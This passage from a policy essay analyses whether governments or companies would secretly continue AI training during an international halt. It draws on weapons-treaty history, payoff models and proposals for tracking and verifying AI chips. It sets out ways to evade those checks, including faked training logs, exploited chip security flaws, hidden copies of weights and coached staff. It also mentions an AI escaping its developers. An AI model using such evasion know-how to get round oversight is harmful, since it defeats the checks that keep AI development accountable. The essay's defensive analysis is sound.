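The large secret programmes continued where inspectors could not go. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and in Iraq inspectors mostly visited sites that the government had declared. The prospect of inspections seems to have had some effect even on the Soviet leadership. In November 1986 the Politburo discussed destroying its biological stockpiles, when it expected that a treaty on chemical weapons would bring foreign visitors to its military sites. But the plan left the rest of the programme in place, and Leitenberg believes destruction did not begin until late 1989.

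Governments also cheated when they thought they needed the weapon and had an innocent explanation for the work. Many Soviet officials believed, or claimed to believe, that the United States was cheating. Saddam told Jafar that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Some of Biopreparat's staff were developing vaccines, so it could say that was its work. The American and South African governments, by contrast, had come to see little military value in the weapons they gave up.

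Work was also more likely to continue if the people and contracts stayed together. The surveillance projects survived because a new sponsor took over the contractors, often under the same contracts. Fort Detrick's laboratories went to new owners with different work, which made the old programme much harder to restart. A government that wanted an AI halt to last might need to find other work for the researchers.

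None of these features reliably predicts cheating. South Africa built its bombs in secret and still gave them up. The American government suspected the Soviet Union of cheating on biological weapons, especially after Sverdlovsk, but did not restart its own offensive programme. With so few cases, chosen mainly because somebody discovered them, nobody can say how much each feature mattered.

### How hiding AI would compare

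A large AI training project would be harder to hide than many weapons laboratories. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 100,000 H100 chips would use about 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use. The chips would also have to come from a supply chain with very few manufacturers. The fermenters at Stepnogorsk, a Soviet bioweapons plant, each held 20,000 litres, but a country could make such equipment itself and run it without the electricity supply of a small city.

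However, an AI project would have a convincing cover story. Soviet scientists had to pretend that weapons plants made vaccines or pesticides, but if a halt allowed existing models to keep running, a data centre could actually serve millions of customers while some of its chips trained a forbidden model.

Weapons also leave physical traces. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation, anthrax from a facility in Sverdlovsk killed people downwind, and impurities in the sarin used at Khan Shaykhun helped investigators connect the attack to Syria's stockpile. The only comparable traces that training a model leaves outside the data centre are heat and power demand, which don't show what the chips are computing.

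A hidden reserve would be easier to keep in AI than in any of these cases, because an engineer could copy a model's weights and then delete the original in front of inspectors. The CIA officer could keep the toxin only by not handing it over to the Army for destruction. Journalists who watched the US Army destroy its biological weapons could see that those particular weapons were gone, but watching a company delete a file would prove very little about whether copies remained.

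People who knew the secret helped expose the Soviet programme, the surveillance projects and the CIA toxins. A secret AI programme would need far fewer people than the 65,000 in the Soviet programme, perhaps a few hundred. There would be fewer potential defectors, and a government could watch them more closely. But many leading AI researchers have worked in several companies or countries, and their former colleagues would notice if they disappeared from public life. Soviet biologists in closed institutes had much less contact with foreigners.

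AI also changes faster than these weapons did. The CIA's toxins stayed hidden for five years and Iraq's programme for ten, both longer than the four years ChatGPT had existed by November 2026. A defector or an inspector might expose a secret AI project after just two or three years, but by then it could have a large lead over everyone who had stopped.

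## When a state or company gains from continuing in secret

A government that kept developing AI during a halt could gain a large lead over the countries that had stopped. But other countries might find out, or the project might cause the next disaster. A simple model helps compare these possibilities and shows how much the government's choice depends on what it believes about its rivals.

### A simple payoff model

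The expected gain from a secret project, compared with really stopping, is:

(chance it stays hidden × chance it succeeds × value of success) − (chance of detection × penalty) − (added risk of disaster × cost of disaster) − running cost

The added risk is only the danger that this project creates, so it is small if another country's project would probably cause a disaster anyway.

The numbers in this example are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. The project has a 60% chance of staying hidden and a 50% chance of success. The government would lose 60 from exposure and 400 from a disaster. Running the project costs 5.

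| | If the rival has stopped | If the rival is continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 160 = 48 |
| Penalty | −0.4 × 60 = −24 | −0.4 × 60 = −24 |
| Added risk of disaster | −0.15 × 400 = −60 | −0.03 × 400 = −12 |
| Running cost | −5 | −5 |
| Expected gain | −59 | +7 |

Cheating is clearly a mistake if the rival has really stopped, but slightly worthwhile if the rival is continuing. Of the 66-point difference between the two cases, 18 points come from the greater value of success against an active rival, since it also keeps that rival from pulling ahead. The other 48 come from the added risk, because a government that already feels endangered by a rival's project has less reason to hold back its own.

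A government would rarely be certain whether its rival is cheating. If it puts the probability at q, its expected gain from cheating is −59(1 − q) + 7q, which is positive only when q is above about 89%. This threshold falls quickly if secrets are easier to keep. With an 80% chance of staying hidden, the two results become −37 and +35, and the expected gain is positive once q is just over 51%. If inspectors instead raised the chance of detection from 40% to just over 45%, the expected gain from cheating would be negative even if the rival were certainly cheating.

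When the rival has stopped, the project loses 15 even with no chance of detection (0.5 × 100 − 60 − 5). So in this example, inspectors prevent cheating mainly by showing each government that the other has stopped. Without inspectors, a government that wrongly suspects its rival may start a secret project, and the rival then has good reason to start one too.

The model leaves out timing. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage lists possible penalties for breaking an AI agreement, including an end to chip exports, tariffs, visa bans, trade embargoes and, in extreme cases, the threat of military action. These would work best against an unfinished project. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that inspectors provide "information, not a warning" if they detect a forbidden training run only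 after its owner has finished and copied the AI model. By then the owner might also be strong enough to ignore the penalty.

The model also treats a government as one person who bears all the losses. The Soviet biologists who wanted a larger weapons programme got money and laboratories from it, while the residents of Sverdlovsk bore much of the risk. Finally, a government has more than two choices. It could also leave the agreement openly or hide a copy of a finished AI model. Hiding a copy costs almost nothing and adds little danger until somebody runs it, so it will often look better in this calculation than an active project.

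### Tan's "suicide region"

In *The Suicide Region* (December 2025), the finance researcher David Tan argues that once a race has begun, the size of the possible disaster has no effect on the decision to go ahead. Economists usually expect investors to wait when a mistake would be very expensive. Tan's argument is meant to explain why the United States and China were instead speeding up AI development while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe.

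The revised paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), describes two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do all the mental work people do. The first to deploy it wins nearly the whole prize, but if the AI is unsafe, both states suffer equally. Safety research takes time and has diminishing returns. After t years, the probability π that the AI is safe is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is how fast researchers learn. If λ were 0.16, the AI would have a 55% chance of being safe after five years and 80% after ten.

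Let V be the value of safe AGI, D the cost of a disaster to each state, I the cost of deployment and S the loser's share of the prize. The payoffs are then:

- Deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Waiting while the rival deploys: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both. When a state compares the two options, the terms cancel out.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that V is 60, π is 80%, D is 400, I is 10 and the loser gets nothing. Deploying first gives 48 − 80 − 10 = −42, but waiting gives −80. If the disaster were twice as bad, the results would be −122 and −160, so deploying would still be better by 38.

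In this example, a state will rush to deploy if AGI is worth more than I/π, or 12.5. Without a rival, deploying would make sense only if AGI were worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, or 112.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region, because states in it deploy an AI that they expect to leave them worse off. Doubling the harm from a disaster raises the upper limit to 212.5 but doesn't change the lower one, so the region is wider when a disaster would be worse. In a shorter version of the argument, the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, Tan writes that mutually assured destruction is therefore "no longer a deterrent".

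### When a warning shot speeds up the race

A warning shot might convince both governments that an AI disaster would be worse than they had thought. In Tan's model, this doesn't change the advantage of going first, because the severity of the disaster, D, cancels out. But if each government trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, the advantage includes an extra term, D × (π_self − π_rival), which Tan calls the saviour premium. Expecting a worse disaster then gives each government more reason to go first.

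If a government thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 70%, the premium is 400 × 0.1 = 40. If a warning shot doubles its estimate of D, the premium doubles to 80. The government then has a stronger reason to hurry and believes that hurrying protects the world. Both governments can believe this, though at most one of them can be right.

The formula also allows a more hopeful result, which Tan does not discuss. If a country's own AI caused the disaster, its government might lose confidence in its safety work and decide that its rival was more careful. Reversing the probabilities makes the premium −40, so deploying first is worth 8 less than letting the rival go first (0.7 × 60 − 10 − 40 = −8). The disaster could therefore slow the country that caused it and speed up its rival.

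### Changing the payoffs

Tan doubts that a voluntary pause would last, because it would not change these payoffs, and prefers two measures that would. Under the first, a developer would have to deposit money before deploying AGI and would lose the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The rival would lose nothing, so this cost would not cancel out. Tan calculates that a deposit of 2D, or 800 in the example, would make a state as cautious as someone who cared equally about both countries.

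Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and thinks the measure is better suited to disasters that people would survive. The deposit could perhaps be smaller. According to the paper's text, a developer that deploys without a certificate always loses its deposit, but in the equations it does so only if the AI is unsafe. If the loss were certain, a deposit of 160 would have the same effect as one of 800.

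The second measure is to share the prize, for instance through a treaty that gives the loser part of the profits from AGI. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 47% of the prize for both states to be cautious enough. The loser would also have to trust the winner to pay, because nobody could enforce the treaty if AGI gave its owner control over everyone else.

Tan also supports verification, but expects it to work better early in a race than late. A government that knows its rival is years from success can take its time. If inspectors report that the rival is nearly finished, the government may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

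### Would the rival go ahead anyway?

The result depends heavily on what happens to a state that waits. Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, where a country that does not attack can expect to survive. Waiting is then worth 0, so the harm from war does not cancel out, and a worse war makes an attack less attractive. A halt that both sides keep works the same way. In the example, deploying would still give −42, but waiting would give 0 because nobody would deploy. The suicide region therefore applies to governments that expect their rival to go ahead whatever they do.

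*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, presents a model that allows for restraint. Two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating by spending less on safety. The winner receives A and the other country receives B. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss c. A country that does not accelerate has only a probability x of beating one that does.

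Accelerating against a cautious rival is worth an extra (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each does better by accelerating. If c is larger, neither country gains by breaking mutual restraint first.

For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 20%. The gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 80 = 24. If the shared cost is 10, both countries race. If a disaster convinces them that the cost is 40, they can both hold back without regret. But racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, so a country should accelerate if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that its rival is accelerating. This threshold is much lower than the 89% in the earlier example because neither country has to hide anything or face a penalty.

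Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the decision before a race begins, whereas the suicide region applies to a race already under way. By halting after a disaster, governments would be trying to return to the situation before the race. They could succeed only if each could see that the other had gone back too.

Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which the countries choose repeatedly until one develops AGI. Cooperation is easier when AGI seems far off, because each country has more to lose from years of retaliation. It is also easier when cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime. Countries can retaliate only against cheating they discover, so secrecy weakens the threat.

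### Does the winner take everything?

Tan's other strong assumption is that the loser gets almost nothing. In a chapter of the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon says he thinks AGI is unlikely to let a country dominate a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion.

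If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that lost the race would keep its independence and could probably buy or copy some of the technology, so it would lose much less than Tan assumes. This weakens the pressure to race but, in Tan's model, does not remove it. If the loser received 30% of the prize, the example's lower threshold would rise from 12.5 to about 31. AGI's value of 60 would still exceed that threshold, so both states would rush.

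Even if Fearon's argument is correct, leaders act on what they believe. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, quotes President Trump as saying in July, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." A president who believes this will treat the loser's share as close to zero. AI companies have a reason to encourage the belief because it helps them attract investment.

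Tan acknowledges further simplifications in the model. It has only two players, and a disaster hurts both equally. More players would not change the main result, but unequal harm would. A country that expected to suffer less from a rival's failed AI than from its own would have more reason to wait. The model also covers only open deployment. It includes no chance of detection and no penalty for breaking an agreement, so it is of little use for judging whether a government could run a secret project without being caught or punished.

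### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Governments often refuse to let inspectors in, even though reassurance is valuable. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would gain more from using what it learned than from keeping the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions, so two countries that would both prefer to disarm fail to reach a deal.

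In their mathematical model, a deal is always possible if inspectors learn only whether the other side is complying. This is true however tempting it is to cheat, because inspectors could then watch everything without endangering the inspected country. The trade-off between transparency and security is therefore what prevents agreement.

Iraq in the 1990s shows how the trade-off can contribute to war. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspecting either would have revealed how to get past his guards. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he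 was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman believe that the war would not have happened without this trade-off. That is a strong claim, because the war had other causes too.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies could easily count battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards. Aircraft factories and conscripts could switch quickly between civilian and military work, so limits on them needed inspections. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how few weapons it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it might have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

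Negotiators can sometimes make the trade-off less severe. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept the same inspections at home. The treaty the two countries signed in 1987 gave inspectors continuous access to only one missile factory on each side. At the Soviet plant, a sensor checked whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

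Like battleships, AI data centres are large and easy to find, but the same chips may serve hospitals, banks and spies. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Inspectors might examine how many chips a site had, how they were connected and how busy they were to check that a run stayed within the limit. They could then learn how quickly the country could gather computing power for an emergency, where its bottlenecks were, which sites did military work and perhaps how a company trained its best models.

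Better monitoring technology does not necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that the tools that detect cheating can also be used to find military secrets. Daley describes a vicious circle in which a country that fears spying restricts the data it shares, the other side becomes less certain and asks for more, and the request confirms the first country's fears. A future AI could also learn much more from records that seem harmless today.

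The country in the lead may have the least reason to want a deal, since its rivals would learn from monitoring how far ahead it was. An enemy could also use inspectors' records to choose which buildings to attack. That risk matters particularly in the standoff Hendrycks and colleagues describe, where states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. Barnett and Scher worry that such a standoff is stable only while countries can see one another's projects. The threat of sabotage also gives each country a reason to hide its own.

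Politicians as well as engineers decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a scientific calculation. The talks failed, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check.

An honest government that refuses inspections for good reasons can look like a dishonest one. In the payoff model, its refusal raises the rival's estimate of q, perhaps enough to make a secret project worthwhile for the rival. An independent inspectorate could report only whether each country was complying, if both sides trusted it to keep everything else confidential. The CIA's use of inspectors in Iraq gives governments reason to doubt that an inspectorate would protect their secrets.

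### How a company's calculation differs

A company that breaks a halt risks being caught and punished by its own government. Police can search its offices without a treaty, and a court can send its managers to prison. Officials who run a secret project for their government face little risk of a search or prison, at least while that government stays in power.

Even so, companies sometimes cheat on a large scale. For about seven years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. University researchers in the United States noticed the difference in 2014, and in September 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million cars had the software. Its shares lost about a third of their value in two days. The scandal has cost it more than €30 billion, and two employees went to prison in the United States. The penalty was severe,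 but the managers responsible had presumably not expected anyone to find out.

A company would usually gain less than a state from secretly developing a better model. An army can use a secret model to plan operations or break into computers, but a company makes most of its money from customers, who would notice a model that was much better than the law allowed. The company could still use the model privately to write software or trade shares. It could also release the improvements gradually and say they came from better engineering of its existing models.

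On the other hand, much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. A company can lose no more than everything it owns. Suppose that is 50 in the payoff model, compared with a loss of 400 for the whole country. If the rival has stopped and the other numbers stay the same, a 15% added risk reduces the company's expected gain by only 7.5. Its penalty is also capped at 50, so a 40% chance of detection reduces the gain by another 20, leaving 30 − 20 − 7.5 − 5 = −2.5. A government in the same position would expect to lose 59. A company therefore has less reason to restrain itself, and the law has to make up the difference with penalties or a higher chance of detection.

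A company that expects to go bankrupt has even less to fear from a fine. A long halt could put specialist AI developers in this position, though it would also save them the cost of developing new models. The threat of prison would still deter their managers.

Some investors would press a struggling company to take risks, but others, such as pension funds that own shares in hundreds of companies, would lose much more from a disaster than they could gain from one developer's success. A publicly traded company must also publish audited accounts. Those accounts would have to include the cost of tens of thousands of chips, and hiding a large project from shareholders could be fraud.

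Secrets are also more likely to leak from a company than from a government, which can classify its project and prosecute anyone who talks. Company employees can resign, join a competitor or speak to a regulator, and most have no security clearance to lose. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report violations of securities law 10% to 30% of the money it collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million. A similar reward for reporting forbidden AI training could exceed several years of an engineer's salary.

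These differences largely disappear if the government wants the company to continue. Prosecutors would then leave it alone, the state could pay its costs, and secrecy laws would help silence its staff. The government might also take over the work. Barnett and Scher ask in their research agenda how a US national project could bring private developers into a single government effort. Nuclear technology provides a precedent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government ownership of all the country's plants for making bomb material, and private companies could not own reactors until the law changed in 1954.

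A president might need new legislation to take over an AI company. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority. After a catastrophe, Congress might well grant that authority. The prospect of a takeover could discourage a company from secret work, since the government might seize the results, or encourage it if the company hoped to become the government's main contractor.

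Doubt about rivals affects companies much as it affects states. Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if a competitor did so first. Within one country, however, a regulator can inspect all the companies and protect their trade secrets by law, so the trade-off between transparency and security is milder than it is between hostile states.

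Companies may even welcome some restrictions. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Perry World House, note that companies have often joined restrictive agreements to charge higher prices, keep access to valuable markets or get help from governments. They expect AI companies to have similar reasons for joining agreements on military AI. A halt would restrict companies much more, though it would also protect today's leading companies from rivals who might overtake them.

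### When fear is enough to keep a government honest

A secret project also endangers the country that runs it, which gives its government a selfish reason to comply with a halt. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to build superintelligence would be extremely dangerous for the United States itself if its supporters' usual assumptions are true. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states will do whatever they need to survive. A race could provoke a war with a frightened rival or end in the loss of control over the AI, and success could undermine liberal democracy at home.

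They call the situation a trust dilemma. Each country would rather stop if the other stops, and continues only because it fears that the other won't. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post from August 2026, likewise disputes that racing is the best choice whatever a rival does. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that conditions for cooperation could arise when a model of the race includes AI's accumulating risks.

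In the payoff model, if the rival has stopped and there is no chance of detection, a secret project gains 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45 before counting the danger. If a disaster would mean a loss of 400, the government will comply out of self-interest when it thinks the project raises the chance of disaster by more than about 11 percentage points. A government that puts the increase at 5 points would expect to gain 25 by cheating, but with the 40% chance of detection from the original example, it would expect to lose 19. Inspectors therefore matter most for governments that are less afraid of a disaster.

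Each government must also be able to see that the other is afraid. A government can easily claim to be afraid while it continues in secret. Even the deaths at Sverdlovsk did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme. Abraham and colleagues think cooperation needs common knowledge of the danger, where each government understands the danger, knows that the other does, and knows that the other knows this. Brundage adds that the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis had shown both how easily they could blunder into nuclear war.

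The type of disaster would probably matter as much as its size. If criminals used a public model to make a virus, a government could reasonably decide that a well-guarded secret laboratory added very little risk. If an AI escaped from its developers, every government with a similar project would have more reason to worry about its own. Even then, officials might blame the developer's carelessness and conclude that their own engineers would do better. They would be more likely to stop if investigators traced the failure to a training method that everyone used.

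## Tracking AI chips and checking how they are used

A government that suspects its rival of training AI in secret can start by looking for the chips. Frontier training takes thousands of them, and very few factories make them. Inspectors would first have to find the existing chips, then track new ones as they leave the factory. Owners would bring the chips to declared sites, where inspectors could check how they were being used.

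The MIRI proposal mentioned earlier, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains a draft treaty that follows these steps.

### What members would agree to

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto decisions. A technical body under them would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules. Other countries would have a reason to join because non-members generally could not buy AI chips. Taiwan's chip factories complicate the agreement because China does not recognise Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which it is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors.

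The draft limits training by the number of operations. The times below use the same practical speed for an H100 as before.

| Operations in a training run | Rule | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No report needed | Up to 7 hours |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Report in advance, approval and monitoring | 7 hours to 29 days |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | More than 29 days |
| Above 10^23, to improve a model that predates the agreement | Banned | More than 3 days |

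Grok 4's training run used about 500 times as much computing as the draft would allow. Even DeepSeek-V3, a much cheaper Chinese model, used three times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and better algorithms will get more out of the same number of operations.

A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computing required. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, so that a new method could not make a permitted run unexpectedly powerful. An unfamiliar technique would also be evidence of forbidden research. The technical body could examine copies of the model during training and order a pause. It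 could also make exceptions for uses such as medical AI or self-driving cars, some of which could exceed the upper limit.

### Counting existing chips

Within 120 days, each country would have to locate every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Governments could require owners to report their chips, then compare the reports with sales records, electricity use and interviews with people who build data centres.

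Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. Countries could therefore declare the largest sites within ten days and smaller ones later, but a slower schedule would give anyone cheating more time to move chips.

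Small errors in the count would matter. If inspectors missed 1% of a world stock of about 40 million H100-equivalents, the missing 400,000 could repeat Grok 4's training run in about five weeks.

The count would also start from poor records, because smugglers have already moved many chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, studied six months of government records and concluded that its tally of diverted chips was almost certainly too low. It also examined Megaspeed, whose complicated ownership may have ties to China. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into Southeast Asia from 2022 to 2025, enough to buy about 150,000 H100s at $30,000 each. Inspectors would have to locate this hardware, though the possible ties do not prove that it went to China.

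### New chips and declared sites

Monitoring new production should be easier. Inspectors would start at the factories that make processors and high-bandwidth memory, then follow the chips through packaging, testing and assembly to their installation at a declared site. AI chips are easy to tell apart from phone chips, partly because they have so much of this memory. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

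Members could sell chips to one another fairly freely, but selling the machines that make chips would need American and Chinese consent. Most chips are useful for only a few years, whereas a factory could keep supplying a country long after it left the agreement. The United States and China could also limit annual production to prevent stockpiling.

Large data centres would stay in place under their current owners. Owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them to a larger site and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. Each country would give inspectors a list of its chips, update it at least every 90 days and announce any transfer 14 days ahead. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, since owners could otherwise report working chips as scrap.

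Destroying all the chips would make it harder for a country to leave the agreement and race ahead. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding the supply chain and data centres might take a decade or more, while a country with chips already installed could start training almost at once. They still favour keeping the chips so that people can go on using existing models.

### Checking what the chips do

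The simplest check is to make sure that the chips have no power. Inspectors could disconnect them, seal the equipment and install cameras, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites. This would reveal little beyond how many chips the owner had and where they were. However, the owner would lose all use of the chips, and renting 100,000 H100s costs $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year. The draft treaty uses this method as a fallback wherever inspectors cannot otherwise rule out forbidden work.

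Inspectors could hinder the training of new models, while letting owners run existing ones, by limiting the connections between groups of chips. Suppose several groups are training a model with a trillion weights and must exchange two terabytes of corrections after each step. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, each exchange would take nearly four and a half hours, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Sending text to 1,000 users would take only a few megabits a second. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could impose such limits with minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need to examine the cables but not the code, so the owner would reveal few secrets.

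However, the limit would not stop a group of chips from training a model by itself. The isolated group of 128 H100s described at the start could perform 10^23 operations in about three weeks, enough to reach the draft's limit on improving an old model. Reinforcement learning is a particular problem because much of it is running the model, which the slow connection allows. Inspectors would need to combine this method with another.

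Inspectors could measure electricity use, heat and the volume of network traffic from outside the chips. This is fairly cheap and reveals little about the content of the work. But a government could disguise training by making its power use look like that of another task. Scher and Thiergart expect the measurements to work better if inspectors can briefly see the code and learn which patterns go with which tasks.

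A more thorough method is to account for all the computing a site has done. The owner keeps a log, and inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of the work to see whether they get the same results. In 90 days, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. To rule out a forbidden run of 10^24 operations, inspectors would have to account for about 97% of that capacity. At a site with 100,000 H100s, they would have to account for 99.7%.

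Repeating only a random sample of the logged work makes checking more practical. If 3% of the segments were false, inspectors who repeated 100 random ones would have about a 95% chance of including at least one false segment (1 − 0.97^100). They would still have to recognise it as false, and researchers have found ways to fake the records of a training run.

Repeating the work also requires the owner's code, data and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. The two sides could repeat it in a data centre that both trust. The inspecting side would supply and guard the chips, and the owner would control the doors and cables so that little more than a pass or fail result could leave. Scher and Thiergart call building such a data centre "a tall order".

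A network tap would record a sample of the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. A related design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor beside each AI chip in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Manufacturers would have to make these devices in large numbers, and owners would worry that they contained spying equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that both sides approve a simple, public design, scan the finished devices and take some apart.

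The most revealing method relies on the AI chip itself. A feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could make the chip sign a record of every task. Another feature, Confidential Computing, could let inspectors test a model without seeing its weights. The UK's AI Security Institute has used this kind of technology in a trial with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

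In principle, an owner could then prove a lot while revealing very little. But hackers have often broken such features, and manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in a finished chip. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The world now has about ten times as much computing power as those 4 million chips provide, though newer chips provide more of it per dollar.

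### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, combine these tools with evidence from people. Inspectors have to establish that the declared work happened, that it was allowed, that the declared chips did nothing else and that no large site is missing from the declaration. A government that wanted to cheat would choose whichever of these is hardest to check. For example, if inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a false log but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, the government would build one.

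The researchers therefore propose six layers, each meant to cover all four points.

| Layer | What it checks | How a government could evade it | What could still catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Exploit a flaw or add one at the factory | Network taps and power sensors |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips matches the declared work | Tamper with the taps, or train where they record nothing | Power sensors and the chips' own records |
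| Power and other sensors, with repeated samples | Whether the declared work explains all the chips' activity | Fake results, or exaggerate how much computing permitted work needs | Network taps, which record the data itself |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything staff know, including hidden sites | Employ a few loyal people | Intelligence agencies, and sensors at declared sites |
| Interviews with staff | Whether their accounts are consistent | Coach them to lie | Chip records that contradict them |
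| National intelligence | Secret purchases, messages and sites | Spread the work out and limit communication | Tracking of chips from the factory |

The first three layers work best on chips that inspectors already know about. To deal with hidden sites, manufacturers could make chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a new licence. Inspectors could also track random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. But chips that disappeared before the agreement would run without a licence, so finding them would depend mostly on people and intelligence agencies.

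Licences would also let whoever issues them switch off another country's AI. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Each country could instead license its own chips while inspectors monitor the licences, which would give the inspectors information but no veto.

The six layers are designed for much larger projects than the ones MIRI wants to ban. Baker and colleagues aim to check work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Three thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 10^25 operations, ten times the MIRI limit. A thousand H100s could reach that limit in a month, and might go unnoticed because their power use could fall within the sensors' margin of error. A halt at MIRI's limit would need more precise tools or have to rely more on the approved list and physical inspections.

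### What is ready and what needs years

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, but that most other methods needed years of research. They expected that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips, but this estimate assumed somebody would start the work.

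Baker and colleagues largely agree. They think whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with little preparation, but that determined governments could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. They are more optimistic about the long term and found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, though many of those answers have yet to be built or tested.

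Scher and colleagues use an estimate that chips secure enough to resist a capable government that fears exposure would take two to five years to develop. The estimate dates from 2024, and by late 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Adding the devices to existing chips might take another one or two years, while replacing the chips with new ones might take about four. If a catastrophe led to a halt in early 2027, inspectors would therefore have to rely mainly on visits, cameras, cable limits and switching chips off. Governments would have to accept foreign inspectors in their data centres, or lose the use of many chips, when they might have little trust in one another.

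### Chip-location rules in 2026

Technology for locating chips is further ahead, because the United States wants it to catch smugglers. In a ping-based check, a server sends a random number to a chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. By delaying the reply, a smuggler can make the chip seem farther away, but not nearer. But MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's survey warns that a well-equipped attacker could extract the key and use it to reply from somewhere else.

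*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that the method already works in demonstrations on H100s. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, estimates that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's CSET, is more cautious, describing the cost as feasible but "non-trivial" and saying that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It also prefers a more ambitious system, in which a trusted third party runs the servers and physical inspections follow up suspicious results.

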